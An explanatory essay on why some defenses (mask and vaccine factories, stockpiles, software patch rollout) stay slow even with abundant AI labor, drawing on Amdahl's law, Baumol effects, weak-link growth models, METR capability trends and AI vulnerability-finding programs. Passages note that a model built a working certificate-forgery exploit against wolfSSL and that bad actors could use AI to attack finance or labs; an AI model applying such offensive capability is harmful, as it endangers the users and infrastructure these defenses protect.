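# Physically Bottlenecked Defenses That AI Labor Cannot Quickly Accelerate

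## What makes a defense physically slow

AI systems already help people find weaknesses in computer networks, and many researchers expect them to help make biological weapons too. Societies can defend themselves with software fixes, masks, vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early-warning networks for new diseases and spare equipment for the power grid. Some of these defenses can be in place within days, but others take years, and even AI systems that think faster than any engineer would shorten that time only a little.

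A software patch is a fast defense. An engineer finds the flaw, then writes, tests and publishes a correction. Almost every step is reasoning or typing, which AI systems can do in minutes and in thousands of copies at once, and each extra copy of the patch costs almost nothing. The owners of the affected computers still have to install it, and many do so late. A factory that makes protective masks takes longer to set up. AI systems can draw up the plans, but then a crew has to put up the building, a toolmaker has to build the machines, and technicians have to install them and run test batches.

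AI labor means the research, engineering, analysis and planning that AI systems do instead of people. The lead time of a defense is the calendar time from the decision to build it until it is in place and working. How much AI labor can shorten the lead time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence. The critical path sets a project's shortest possible duration.

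In a hypothetical factory project, design takes 3 months, the building permit another 4 and construction another 12, so the building is ready in month 19. A specialist maker needs 18 months from the final design to deliver the machines, which arrive in month 21. Installation takes 3 months and can start only when both the building and the machines are ready. Test runs take 4 more, so the factory opens in month 28. If AI labor cuts the permit stage to a day, the building is ready four months earlier, but the factory still opens in month 28 because installation has to wait for the machines. If the design also takes no time, the machines arrive in month 18 and the factory opens in month 25, so removing seven months of design and permitting shortens the lead time by three months.

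Those remaining 25 months are the irreducible lead time, the part that would be left if all thinking, design and paperwork were instant. (Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law.) A defense is physically slow when the irreducible part makes up most of its lead time.

### Four sources of delay

The delay comes from manufacturing, construction and installation, regulation and trials, and human uptake. AI labor can reduce each of these delays, some much more than others.

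A production line has a maximum speed, so producing more than that requires a second line. Another firm builds the machines for that line in its own factory, which has its own backlog of orders and its own suppliers. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), described this problem for computer chips in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. Chip factories, she said, contain machines that other machines built, and so on down to the raw materials. AI labor can raise a line's yield, find a substitute for a scarce material or plan shifts better. It does much less to shorten the toolmaker's backlog, and it cannot do much to speed up a step with a natural duration, such as growing cells in a tank.

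Construction also has steps like that. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, whether a person or an AI drew the plans. Installation, by contrast, is slow because the work grows with the number of sites. If a defense needs new fittings in 50,000 buildings and a crew finishes one building a day, 100 crews need 500 working days, or about two years. More crews would shorten this, so the supply of trained electricians matters more than the quality of the plan. AI systems can help train electricians and plan their routes.

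AI labor can speed up some parts of regulation and trials but not others. An application to a regulator consists mostly of text and data analysis, and AI labor can plausibly reduce months of that work to days. But if doctors want to know whether a vaccine still protects people after six months, they have to wait six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect drug development to be among the fields that speed up least. Their paper for the research group Forethought, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, groups it with high-energy physics as an area where slow or expensive experiments hold progress back, whereas mathematics and computer science can advance through reasoning and simulation alone. Some regulatory delay is a matter of choice rather than a shortage of labor or machinery, since a legislature can vote to cut a 90-day comment period to 30 days.

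Human uptake is the least physical of the four and may be the hardest to speed up. Masks only protect people who wear them, and operators who have never run a power station by hand need practice before they can. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That is a tenth of a normal waking day, and roughly what people would experience if technology moved ten times faster while they kept learning, arguing and deciding at the old speed. AI advisers could improve the decisions, but people would still have to make them, and parliaments and committees would still meet on their usual dates.

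### The argument for starting slow defenses first

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra expects that AI systems will at some point become good enough to do a large share of defensive research themselves, and hopes that governments and companies will then direct much of that AI labor toward protection. Cotra thinks those systems will think faster and understand their situation better than anyone does today, so they could easily do much of the thinking that people now do about that period. Cotra therefore proposes that people start now on what AI systems will be most "comparatively disadvantaged" in at that time, which is work that inherently takes a long time to set up.

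The argument holds even if AI systems are good at building things, as long as they speed up design more. Suppose they one day reduce a year of vaccine design to a week, and the 28 months of the imaginary factory to 25. A team with a year to spend today would still do more good by starting on the factory, because a year of design done now would save only a week later, while a year of building would save nearly a year.

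Cotra's main physical examples come from biodefense: stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, and the infrastructure in a plan by a colleague, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, to detect and contain new pathogens. Cotra also gives two examples that involve no construction. The first is social consensus. The idea that the United States and China might agree to slow AI down, and use the time to have AI systems work on the resulting problems, would need to circulate for years before politicians considered it. The second is the use of AI inside government, where many small rules make adoption harder than in industry. Cotra fears that companies will end up with fast cars while their regulators have "horses and buggies". Both examples belong under human uptake, and they suggest that physical production is not the only work worth starting early. Factories are easier to plan for than consensus because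 toolmakers can quote delivery dates.

Cotra's second reason to expect AI systems to be weak at this kind of work is that training goes best where success shows quickly. Code either runs or fails, and a reader can judge within minutes whether a plan on paper looks sensible. It takes a year to find out whether somebody has run a one-year project with thousands of people and robots well, so developers have few such results to train on. Wiblin imagined an AI system that designs an excellent protective device and recommends making ten billion of them, but is no use at organizing the production. This is a reasonable extrapolation from how training works today, though it concerns management and would not explain delays that a perfect manager would also face.

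How much this matters depends on how long the period of rapid change lasts. Cotra thinks that, by default, it might take around 12 months to get from AI systems that automate AI research to systems far beyond human ability, and would much prefer that the world spread the change over ten years or more. If builders broke ground on the imaginary factory on the first day of a 12-month window, it would open 13 months after the window closed, even if design and paperwork took no time. Cotra therefore wants people to concentrate on short projects once the window opens, which leaves only the time before it for long ones. With a ten-year window, the same factory could be built four times over, and the argument would lose most of its force. It would also be weaker if robots sped up construction, and Cotra expects robotics to move fairly quickly.

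MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that some problems will arrive before any aligned superintelligence (one that reliably pursues the goals people intend), and that some solutions work only if people begin them beforehand. They therefore reject the common view that everything depends on aligning superintelligence because it could then solve every other problem. Their examples of solutions that must begin early are political, such as agreements to share power and the reform of slow institutions, but the same reasoning applies to physical defenses. A problem can safely be left to later AI only if it will come late enough and its solution will still be available then. An engineered pandemic could fail both conditions, because it might come early and the masks might take two years to make. The paper also recommends stockpiling advanced protective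 equipment, installing germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors and building systems to track new pathogens, all as soon as possible.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also help explain why a lead time can become a bigger problem without getting longer. They expect AI to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and they observe that speeding up technology in general in effect slows down everything that doesn't speed up with it. When they replay the twentieth century at ten times its real pace, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. A shelter-building program that began on the same day as the bomb project and still took two years would finish 21 months after the bombing.

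### Capability in months, construction in years

The best-known measure of how fast AI systems are improving is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR updated its figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the update. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

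If the builders of the imaginary factory had begun in March 2025, they would still have been waiting for their machines in November 2026, and they would open in July 2027. Over 28 months the METR trend, if it held, would go through nearly eight doublings, enough to turn a horizon of one working week into more than four years of full-time work. That last figure deserves little weight, since there are hardly any tasks of that length to test a model on. But the comparison holds even with a good deal of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At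 the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress, which is small next to a lead time of two or three years.

A more serious doubt is whether the measured tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and METR mostly estimates the human times for the longer ones, as Faisal notes. Models did worse on the tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design evaluations that its own staff could use, the staff found none good enough, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. The author and investor Ramez Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared METR-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, where the real figures were around a quarter of an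 hour or less. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

If Naam is right, attacks that need long stretches of messy practical work would come later, giving builders more time. But AI systems that struggle with messy work in an office would also struggle with it on a building site, so defenses would still take a long time to build.

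### Why nobody can date the threat

Forecasts of AI capability have shifted by a year or more within months. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after a new model had reached around 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the software forecasts "much too conservative". The 95% interval around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even current capability was uncertain. METR's November update gives a horizon of a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is well above Cotra's central guess and about equal to the 80th percentile of the January forecast. But METR had added longer tasks to its set in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

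The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has shifted its forecast further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all put the likely arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given only a 50% chance of that before 2029. They changed their minds largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Naam's essay, which reached the opposite conclusion, came out eleven days later.

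These forecasts are about AI research, but defenders need to know when AI will make it much easier to build a pathogen or shut down a power grid. That could happen earlier or later than the forecast dates, because it depends on particular skills that developers may strengthen or hold back in training. A defender who waits until the danger is plain must then wait the full lead time for the defense. A three-year project started now may still finish late if the danger comes in 2027, though a late defense is worth having against a threat that does not go away.

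The order in which AI systems gain skills may matter as much as when they gain them. Cotra's plan for using AI labor in defense depends on having capable, general systems before dangerous ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the possibility that a specialized model very good at designing viruses could come first, before any model has enough knowledge of medicine and society to work out countermeasures. Cotra had a similar worry about AI systems so narrowly good at AI research that nobody can use them for anything else. In either case, AI labor would not be available when it was needed, and people would have to rely on the masks, vaccines and spare equipment they already had.

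## How much time AI labor can save: Amdahl's law, Baumol effects and start dates

Removing all the design and permit work from the imaginary factory cut its 28-month lead time by only three months. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which AI labor speeds up some steps and leaves the others unchanged.

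### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes T months, and thinking takes up a share p of that time. If AI labor makes the thinking s times faster, the thinking takes pT/s months instead of pT. The physical steps still take (1 − p)T. The whole project therefore takes T × ((1 − p) + p/s) months, and dividing the old duration by the new one gives its speedup, S:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As the thinking gets faster, p/s shrinks toward zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If thinking takes up half of a project's time, faster thinking cannot make the project more than twice as fast.

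A software patch might take 30 days, 27 of them spent on thinking, so p is 0.9. If AI labor makes thinking ten times faster, the 27 days become 2.7 and the patch is ready in 5.7 days, more than five times as fast. A large construction project might take 36 months, with 12 months of thinking and 24 of physical work. The same AI labor cuts the 12 months to 1.2, so the project takes 25.2 months, only 1.4 times as fast. If thinking became a hundred times faster, the patch would take about 3.3 days and the construction project 24.1 months. The project cannot take less than 24 months unless somebody also shortens the physical work.

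The computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967) made this argument about parallel processing. Computers then spent about 40% of their instructions on data housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Adding parallel processors could therefore make a computer at most five to seven times faster. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much. For a slow defense, that would mean putting as much effort into faster construction as into faster design.

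Other writers have since applied the law to industries and research projects. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation. Even perfect AI would then make progress about 1.4 times faster, because companies would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, set up production lines and retrain pilots. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a research project's time. Making those steps a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. Neither percentage is a measurement, but even if AI could address half of the aviation problem, the speedup would be only twofold.

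The share p has to be calculated from the critical path, so for the imaginary factory p is 3/28 and the highest possible speedup is 1.12. Counting all seven months of design and permits would more than double the estimate of how much time AI labor could save.

The best-known objection to Amdahl's law is that it assumes a fixed amount of work. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported that a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories ran three practical problems more than 1,000 times faster than a single processor. The sequential part was between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work, so Amdahl's formula would have allowed a speedup of 200 at most. Gustafson explained that people with a bigger computer run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem in less time, and that mostly the parallel part grows.

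People with plenty of AI labor would probably behave in the same way. A security team could find many more flaws in the same month, which would be a real gain. A factory with a deadline gains less from extra thinking, since a better plan opens the factory sooner only if it calls for less physical work. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of AI forecasts, argues that in research, excellent choices of which experiments to run can partly make up for the time each one takes, although the slowest step still limits the whole. If AI systems found a design for the 36-month project that needed six fewer months of physical work, the project would take 19.2 months with the tenfold speedup in thinking. Making the thinking infinitely fast, with the old design, would save only 1.2 months more than the tenfold speedup does. So AI labor might help most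 with slow defenses by choosing things that are quick to build.

### When to start

Amdahl's law gives the length of a project, but a defender also has to decide when to begin. Suppose that a threat will arrive in month 30, and that AI systems that think ten times faster than people will be available from month 12. The defense is a 36-month project, with 12 months of design and then 24 months of physical work. Ten of those 24 months go into groundwork that doesn't depend on the final design, such as preparing the site and bringing in power.

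| Plan | Physical work starts | Defense ready | Compared with the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People design it now, then build it | Month 12 | Month 36 | 6 months late |
| Wait for the AI, then design and build | Month 13.2 | Month 37.2 | 7.2 months late |
| Order an existing design today | Month 0 | Month 24 | 6 months early |
| Do the groundwork now, wait for the AI's design | Month 0 | Month 27.2 | 2.8 months early |

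If people spend the first year on design, they finish only 1.2 months earlier than if they had done nothing and waited for the AI. An existing design ordered today is ready a year before a new one that people start designing today. The groundwork plan is almost as quick as ordering an existing design, and it still gives the defender a design made with the AI's help. Starting early therefore helps mainly when the physical steps start early.

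Builders who need 24 months have to break ground by month 6 to be ready for a threat in month 30. If AI systems arrive in month 12 and design the whole defense in an afternoon, the builders will still finish six months late unless AI also shortens the physical work.

The advice changes if the AI is further away. If it arrives in month 24, a defender who waits for it will have the defense ready in month 49.2, more than 13 months later than if people had designed it themselves. If it arrives in month 6, designers who started in month 0 and handed over their half-finished work would be ready in month 30.6, against 31.2 for those who waited. Early design work therefore saves very little time when the AI comes soon, and a good deal when it comes late. A defender can't be sure which case applies, but early physical work helps in both.

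### The Baumol effect

Costs follow a similar pattern, called the Baumol effect, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. Activities that improve slowly tend to take a growing share of total cost as others become cheap. An electrician may wire a building no faster than ten years ago, but if other industries have become more productive and offer higher wages, the electrician's employer has to match them.

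Suppose a defense program costs $100 million, half for analysis and half for building work. If AI labor makes the analysis ten times cheaper, the analysis costs $5 million and the program costs $55 million. Building work now accounts for 91% of the cost instead of 50%, although its price hasn't changed. If the rest of the economy then booms and the cost of building work rises by half, the program costs $80 million. That is still less than before, but 94% of it pays for building work that AI hasn't made cheaper.

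In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) explained that growth is limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". For example, the number of computers has grown enormously, but the share of American income that goes to them has fallen since 2000 because their price has dropped even faster, while scarce things keep their high prices.

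The Baumol effect is a modest reason to build defenses early, because construction may cost more after an AI boom than before it. But the country would also be richer, so waiting makes defenses harder to afford only if building costs rise faster than the budget that pays for them. The effect also means that extra money will buy less speed than planners expect, since most of it goes to crews and equipment that are in short supply.

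### An economy of weak links

Jones and a colleague, Christopher Tonetti, have built the most detailed model of how slow steps would hold back an economy full of AI. A weak link is a necessary step whose poor performance limits the whole chain, however good the other steps are. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for too little of another. For a list of tasks with outputs Y₁, Y₂ and so on, and leaving out the weights that make some tasks matter more, total output is:

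Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task with infinite output adds nothing to the sum. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, in an economy with two equally costly tasks, doubling the output of one raises total output by about 25%, and making it infinite raises the total by only 35%.

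The model also gives a formula for output growth when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks make up a share c of all costs, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's ceiling, with a share of cost in place of a share of time. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by just under 1% at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, they put the GDP gain at 18%, though the formula gives about 19%.

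These results depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, infinite cognitive work would multiply GDP by almost 3.4. Jones and Tonetti defend the low value with published estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines. These run from about 0.3 to 0.7, and they treat them as an upper limit for σ. They also note that the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% now, as the model predicts for a task that becomes very cheap when σ is below 1. The formula leaves out one source of growth because it assumes that workers whose jobs are automated don't move to the remaining tasks. In practice many would, though retraining takes time.

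To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how many of them machines did in each decade. In the private business sector, the share done by machines rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They then calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. The measurement of automation, which the paper calls "heroic", is its weakest part. If the real pace of automation was only half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The abstract of the February draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a higher figure for the gap, at five points or more.

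In the simulations, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth still rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. The second version assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite by about 2060, a mathematical result that no real economy could reach. Incomes become infinite only once machines have taken over the last weak links, and never do if some essential tasks always need people. Slides that Jones used in May 2026 show growth reaching 13% by 2040 in this version.

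In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the model is a sensible account of past automation but unlikely to persuade anyone who expects fast growth from AI. He was responding to an earlier draft, but the features he criticizes are still there. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks through a single stock of knowledge, whereas firms would have every reason to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. The model has no separate process by which AI improves itself, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. It also assigns each task to either people or machines, although AI often makes people better at tasks they still do. Coey adds that AI could change the parameters the model takes from history, and admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Some economists have begun building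 them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Only some of this would affect the lead times of defenses. Digital workers and self-improving AI would speed up the thinking, which isn't the slow part of the 36-month project. Research on the slow steps could shorten lead times meaningfully, for instance through better machine tools or prefabricated building sections, and robots could shorten them more. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match a typical worker at general labor by about 2030, after which the weak links would be inputs such as energy rather than people.

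Jones and Tonetti's model also differs from a construction schedule in that its slow factor is human labor, while machines improve quickly. A factory that waits 18 months for a toolmaker, by contrast, is waiting for machines. The model therefore supports the general claim that slow, essential steps limit the gains from fast ones, but it can't predict how long a particular defense will take.

### Why weak links may speed up harm

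Weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, could also hasten the damage. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great harm. His example is a bad actor who uses AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Economists usually call their model of weak links the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The seals had turned brittle in the cold and leaked, and the shuttle exploded, killing a crew who would have died even if every other part had been perfect (Conversable Economist, 2026, a blog that summarizes the essay).

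Suppose that a system has 20 essential parts, each with an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year. All 20 work in only about 36% of years. If engineers make 17 of the parts perfect, the system gets through about 86% of years without a failure. That is a big improvement against accidents but a much smaller one against a determined attacker, who can ignore the 17 strong parts and target the other three. A system's security against attack may therefore depend on the slow part that nobody has replaced yet.

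Attackers also have weak links. Someone who wants to release an engineered virus has to design it, make it, keep it stable and spread it, and failing at any step stops the attack. Amdahl's law applies to that project as much as to a mask factory. AI labor shortens an attack a lot if it is mostly code, but less if it needs months of laboratory work. Jones's argument is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks and for attacks on systems where one break spreads to everything else.

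Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, reports that growth may explode only after a 75-year delay, which could give humanity time to deal with problems such as inequality and existential risk from AI. But in his slides for a talk in May, Jones argues that the large benefits arrive slowly while the harms can come quickly, and that people should use the years in between to prepare. If that is right, slow growth doesn't show that the danger is far off.

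### The case for waiting

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mostly argues for starting early, but it accepts that some projects, such as drug discovery, should wait. If AI will soon find drug candidates much faster than people can, a manual search today matters only until that AI arrives. The start-date calculation also supports waiting, since a year of human design brought the defense forward by 1.2 months. Waiting is the better choice for thinking work if the AI will arrive soon and nobody needs the result before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for gathering good data in a field now, because it could let developers train useful AI for that field sooner, and even a few months could matter a great deal.

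Better designs can also make earlier physical work obsolete. Suppose a plant built to today's design costs $200 million and would prevent 60% of the damage from an attack, while a plant designed with AI would prevent all of it. Today's design would be ready in month 24 and the better one in month 37.2, so the early plant matters only if the attack comes in the 13 months between. If the attack would do $20 billion of damage, the early plant would prevent $12 billion of it. With a 10% chance of an attack in that period, the early plant is worth $1.2 billion on average, six times its cost. With a 0.5% chance it is worth $60 million, so waiting is better. The break-even chance is about 1.7%. This treats the early plant as worthless once the better one opens, which probably understates its value, because the new plant could use the old one's site and power supply.

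Building early also ties up money. At 5% interest, holding on to $200 million for three years would earn about $32 million, which raises the break-even chance only from 1.7% to 1.9%. If building costs rose by half, as in the Baumol example, the same plant would cost $100 million more, about three times the interest earned. Interest is therefore seldom a good reason to wait. Waiting makes more sense if the money could buy a quicker defense that protects more people, or if the product goes out of date. For example, a stockpile that expires after five years would need replacing several times before a threat 20 years away.

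Jones's slides suggest that rich countries could afford to spend far more than they do. If people value avoiding a death at $10 million, as American estimates suggest, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones notes that this leaves out how well the spending would work, which is what those who prefer to wait are unsure about. The calculation therefore justifies a large budget without showing that a particular plant should be funded.

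The early plant might also protect against the wrong threat. If it works against only one of five equally likely threats, its average value in the 10% case falls from $1.2 billion to $240 million, barely more than the plant costs. With ten such threats, the value is $120 million and waiting is better. This counts against narrow defenses, such as a production line that can make a vaccine against just one virus, but much less against a mask that filters out any airborne germ or groundwork that several different products could use. Groundwork also lets builders choose a design later. In the start-date example, builders who haven't prepared the site have to settle on a design by month 6 to be ready in month 30. If they have already done ten months of groundwork, they can decide as late as month 16, four months after the AI arrives.

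## Finding and patching software flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or shut a system down. To get rid of one, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix, test the fix and release it. Then the owners of the affected machines have to install it. Programmers do the first five steps once per flaw, but owners have to repeat the installation on every machine, perhaps millions of times, and the programmers often can't make them do it.

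AI labor speeds up finding and patching software flaws more than any defense in the coming sections, but it speeds up some steps more than others. In the imaginary example, AI labor finished the patch five times sooner, but it was only ready for release, and nobody had installed it yet.

### What AI systems have found and fixed

The clearest controlled test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The organizers hid 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, averaging 45 minutes per patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody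 had planted, and patched 11 of them.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that 77% of the flaws were found, but the agency's results page reports 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. Both give the same number of flaws found. The higher figure apparently comes from dividing that number by 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. ARPA-H is the government health research agency that worked on the contest with DARPA.

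DARPA also gives a cost of about $152 per successful task, where a task could be patching a flaw, proving that one existed, or judging a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies more than 2,300 successful tasks, so they must often have solved the same ones. They patched 54 different flaws, planted and real, which works out to about $6,600 each. That is still cheap, since companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars just for reporting a flaw. A bigger limitation is that all 11 patches for real flaws were in Java programs. The systems found six real flaws in C, the language of most operating systems, and patched none of them.

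Models have improved a lot since then. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, to search important software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

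Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Anyone can read the code of these projects, and volunteers often maintain them. One of the flaws it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The model built an attack that would let someone forge a bank website's certificate. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but the fix protects a device only after its manufacturer adopts the new version and the owner installs it.

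### How many of the flaws have been fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software on a dashboard. These were the figures on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to projects | 5,087 |
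| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check, so not every row is a subset of the one before it. By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws. In May they had fixed 75 of 530 serious ones, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because most of the reports were only weeks old. The two shares aren't quite comparable, because the November figure covers flaws of every severity and new reports keep arriving, but there is no sign that maintainers are catching up.

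VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them new since September. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, took those numbers from a separate ledger that Anthropic had been updating in bulk. The dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, so the ledger seems to lag. Even by the dashboard's count, Claude models found about 57 new candidates for every additional fix. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also compares the two sets of numbers and accepts only part of VulnCheck's criticism. The public figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

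VulnCheck's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. The security firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer tool that many programs rely on, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. So the share of fixes is low partly because maintainers have reasonably decided that some reports can wait.

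### Where the time goes

Anthropic calls human checking the slowest step in its process, and it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. When maintainers ask, it sends them reports without checking them first. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that does this regularly for projects that sign up, as Kovacs (2026) described in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. Maintainers get the reports sooner this way but have to check them themselves. Some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

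In May, serious flaws in this program took an average of two weeks to patch, about 450 times as long as the 45 minutes in DARPA's contest. The tasks weren't identical, but much of the extra time was probably spent waiting for volunteers, who have other work and other reports to handle. Customers of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model. Anthropic attributes this faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code, without going through volunteers.

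Testing patches has also become a problem. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Experts in the story thought rushed patches were a major cause of some recent outages, because patches can change core parts of a system. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also reported that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws were bringing systems down. AI labor can write thousands of tests, but many organizations have no spare copy of their live systems to run them on.

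Installing a patch often takes longer than all the steps before it. Software companies usually wait about 45 days after releasing a patch before they publish the details of the flaw, which gives users time to install it. Many take longer. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that over the year organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as the gateways that remote workers log in through. The median fix took 32 days. Attackers exploit the delay. Microsoft patched the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, but 59 days later the worm still spread through Britain's National Health Service, forcing hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

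If a patch takes 30 days to make and it takes another 32 days for half the machines to install it, half are patched by day 62. Making the patch in three days would only move that up to day 35.

### Why hospitals, small firms and factories lag

A hospital may use a scanner around the clock, so restarting it for an update means moving patients. The manufacturer also has to check that the update, such as a new version of Windows, doesn't change how the scanner behaves. A hospital that installs the update on its own may lose technical support. American regulators usually don't require a new review for a change made only for security, so government causes less of this delay than people often assume.

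Small firms often have nobody whose job is to install updates, and many don't know exactly what software they run. AI labor could help a lot by listing a firm's machines, checking which need attention and explaining what to do. An AI agent could even install the updates, if the owner trusted it with the passwords.

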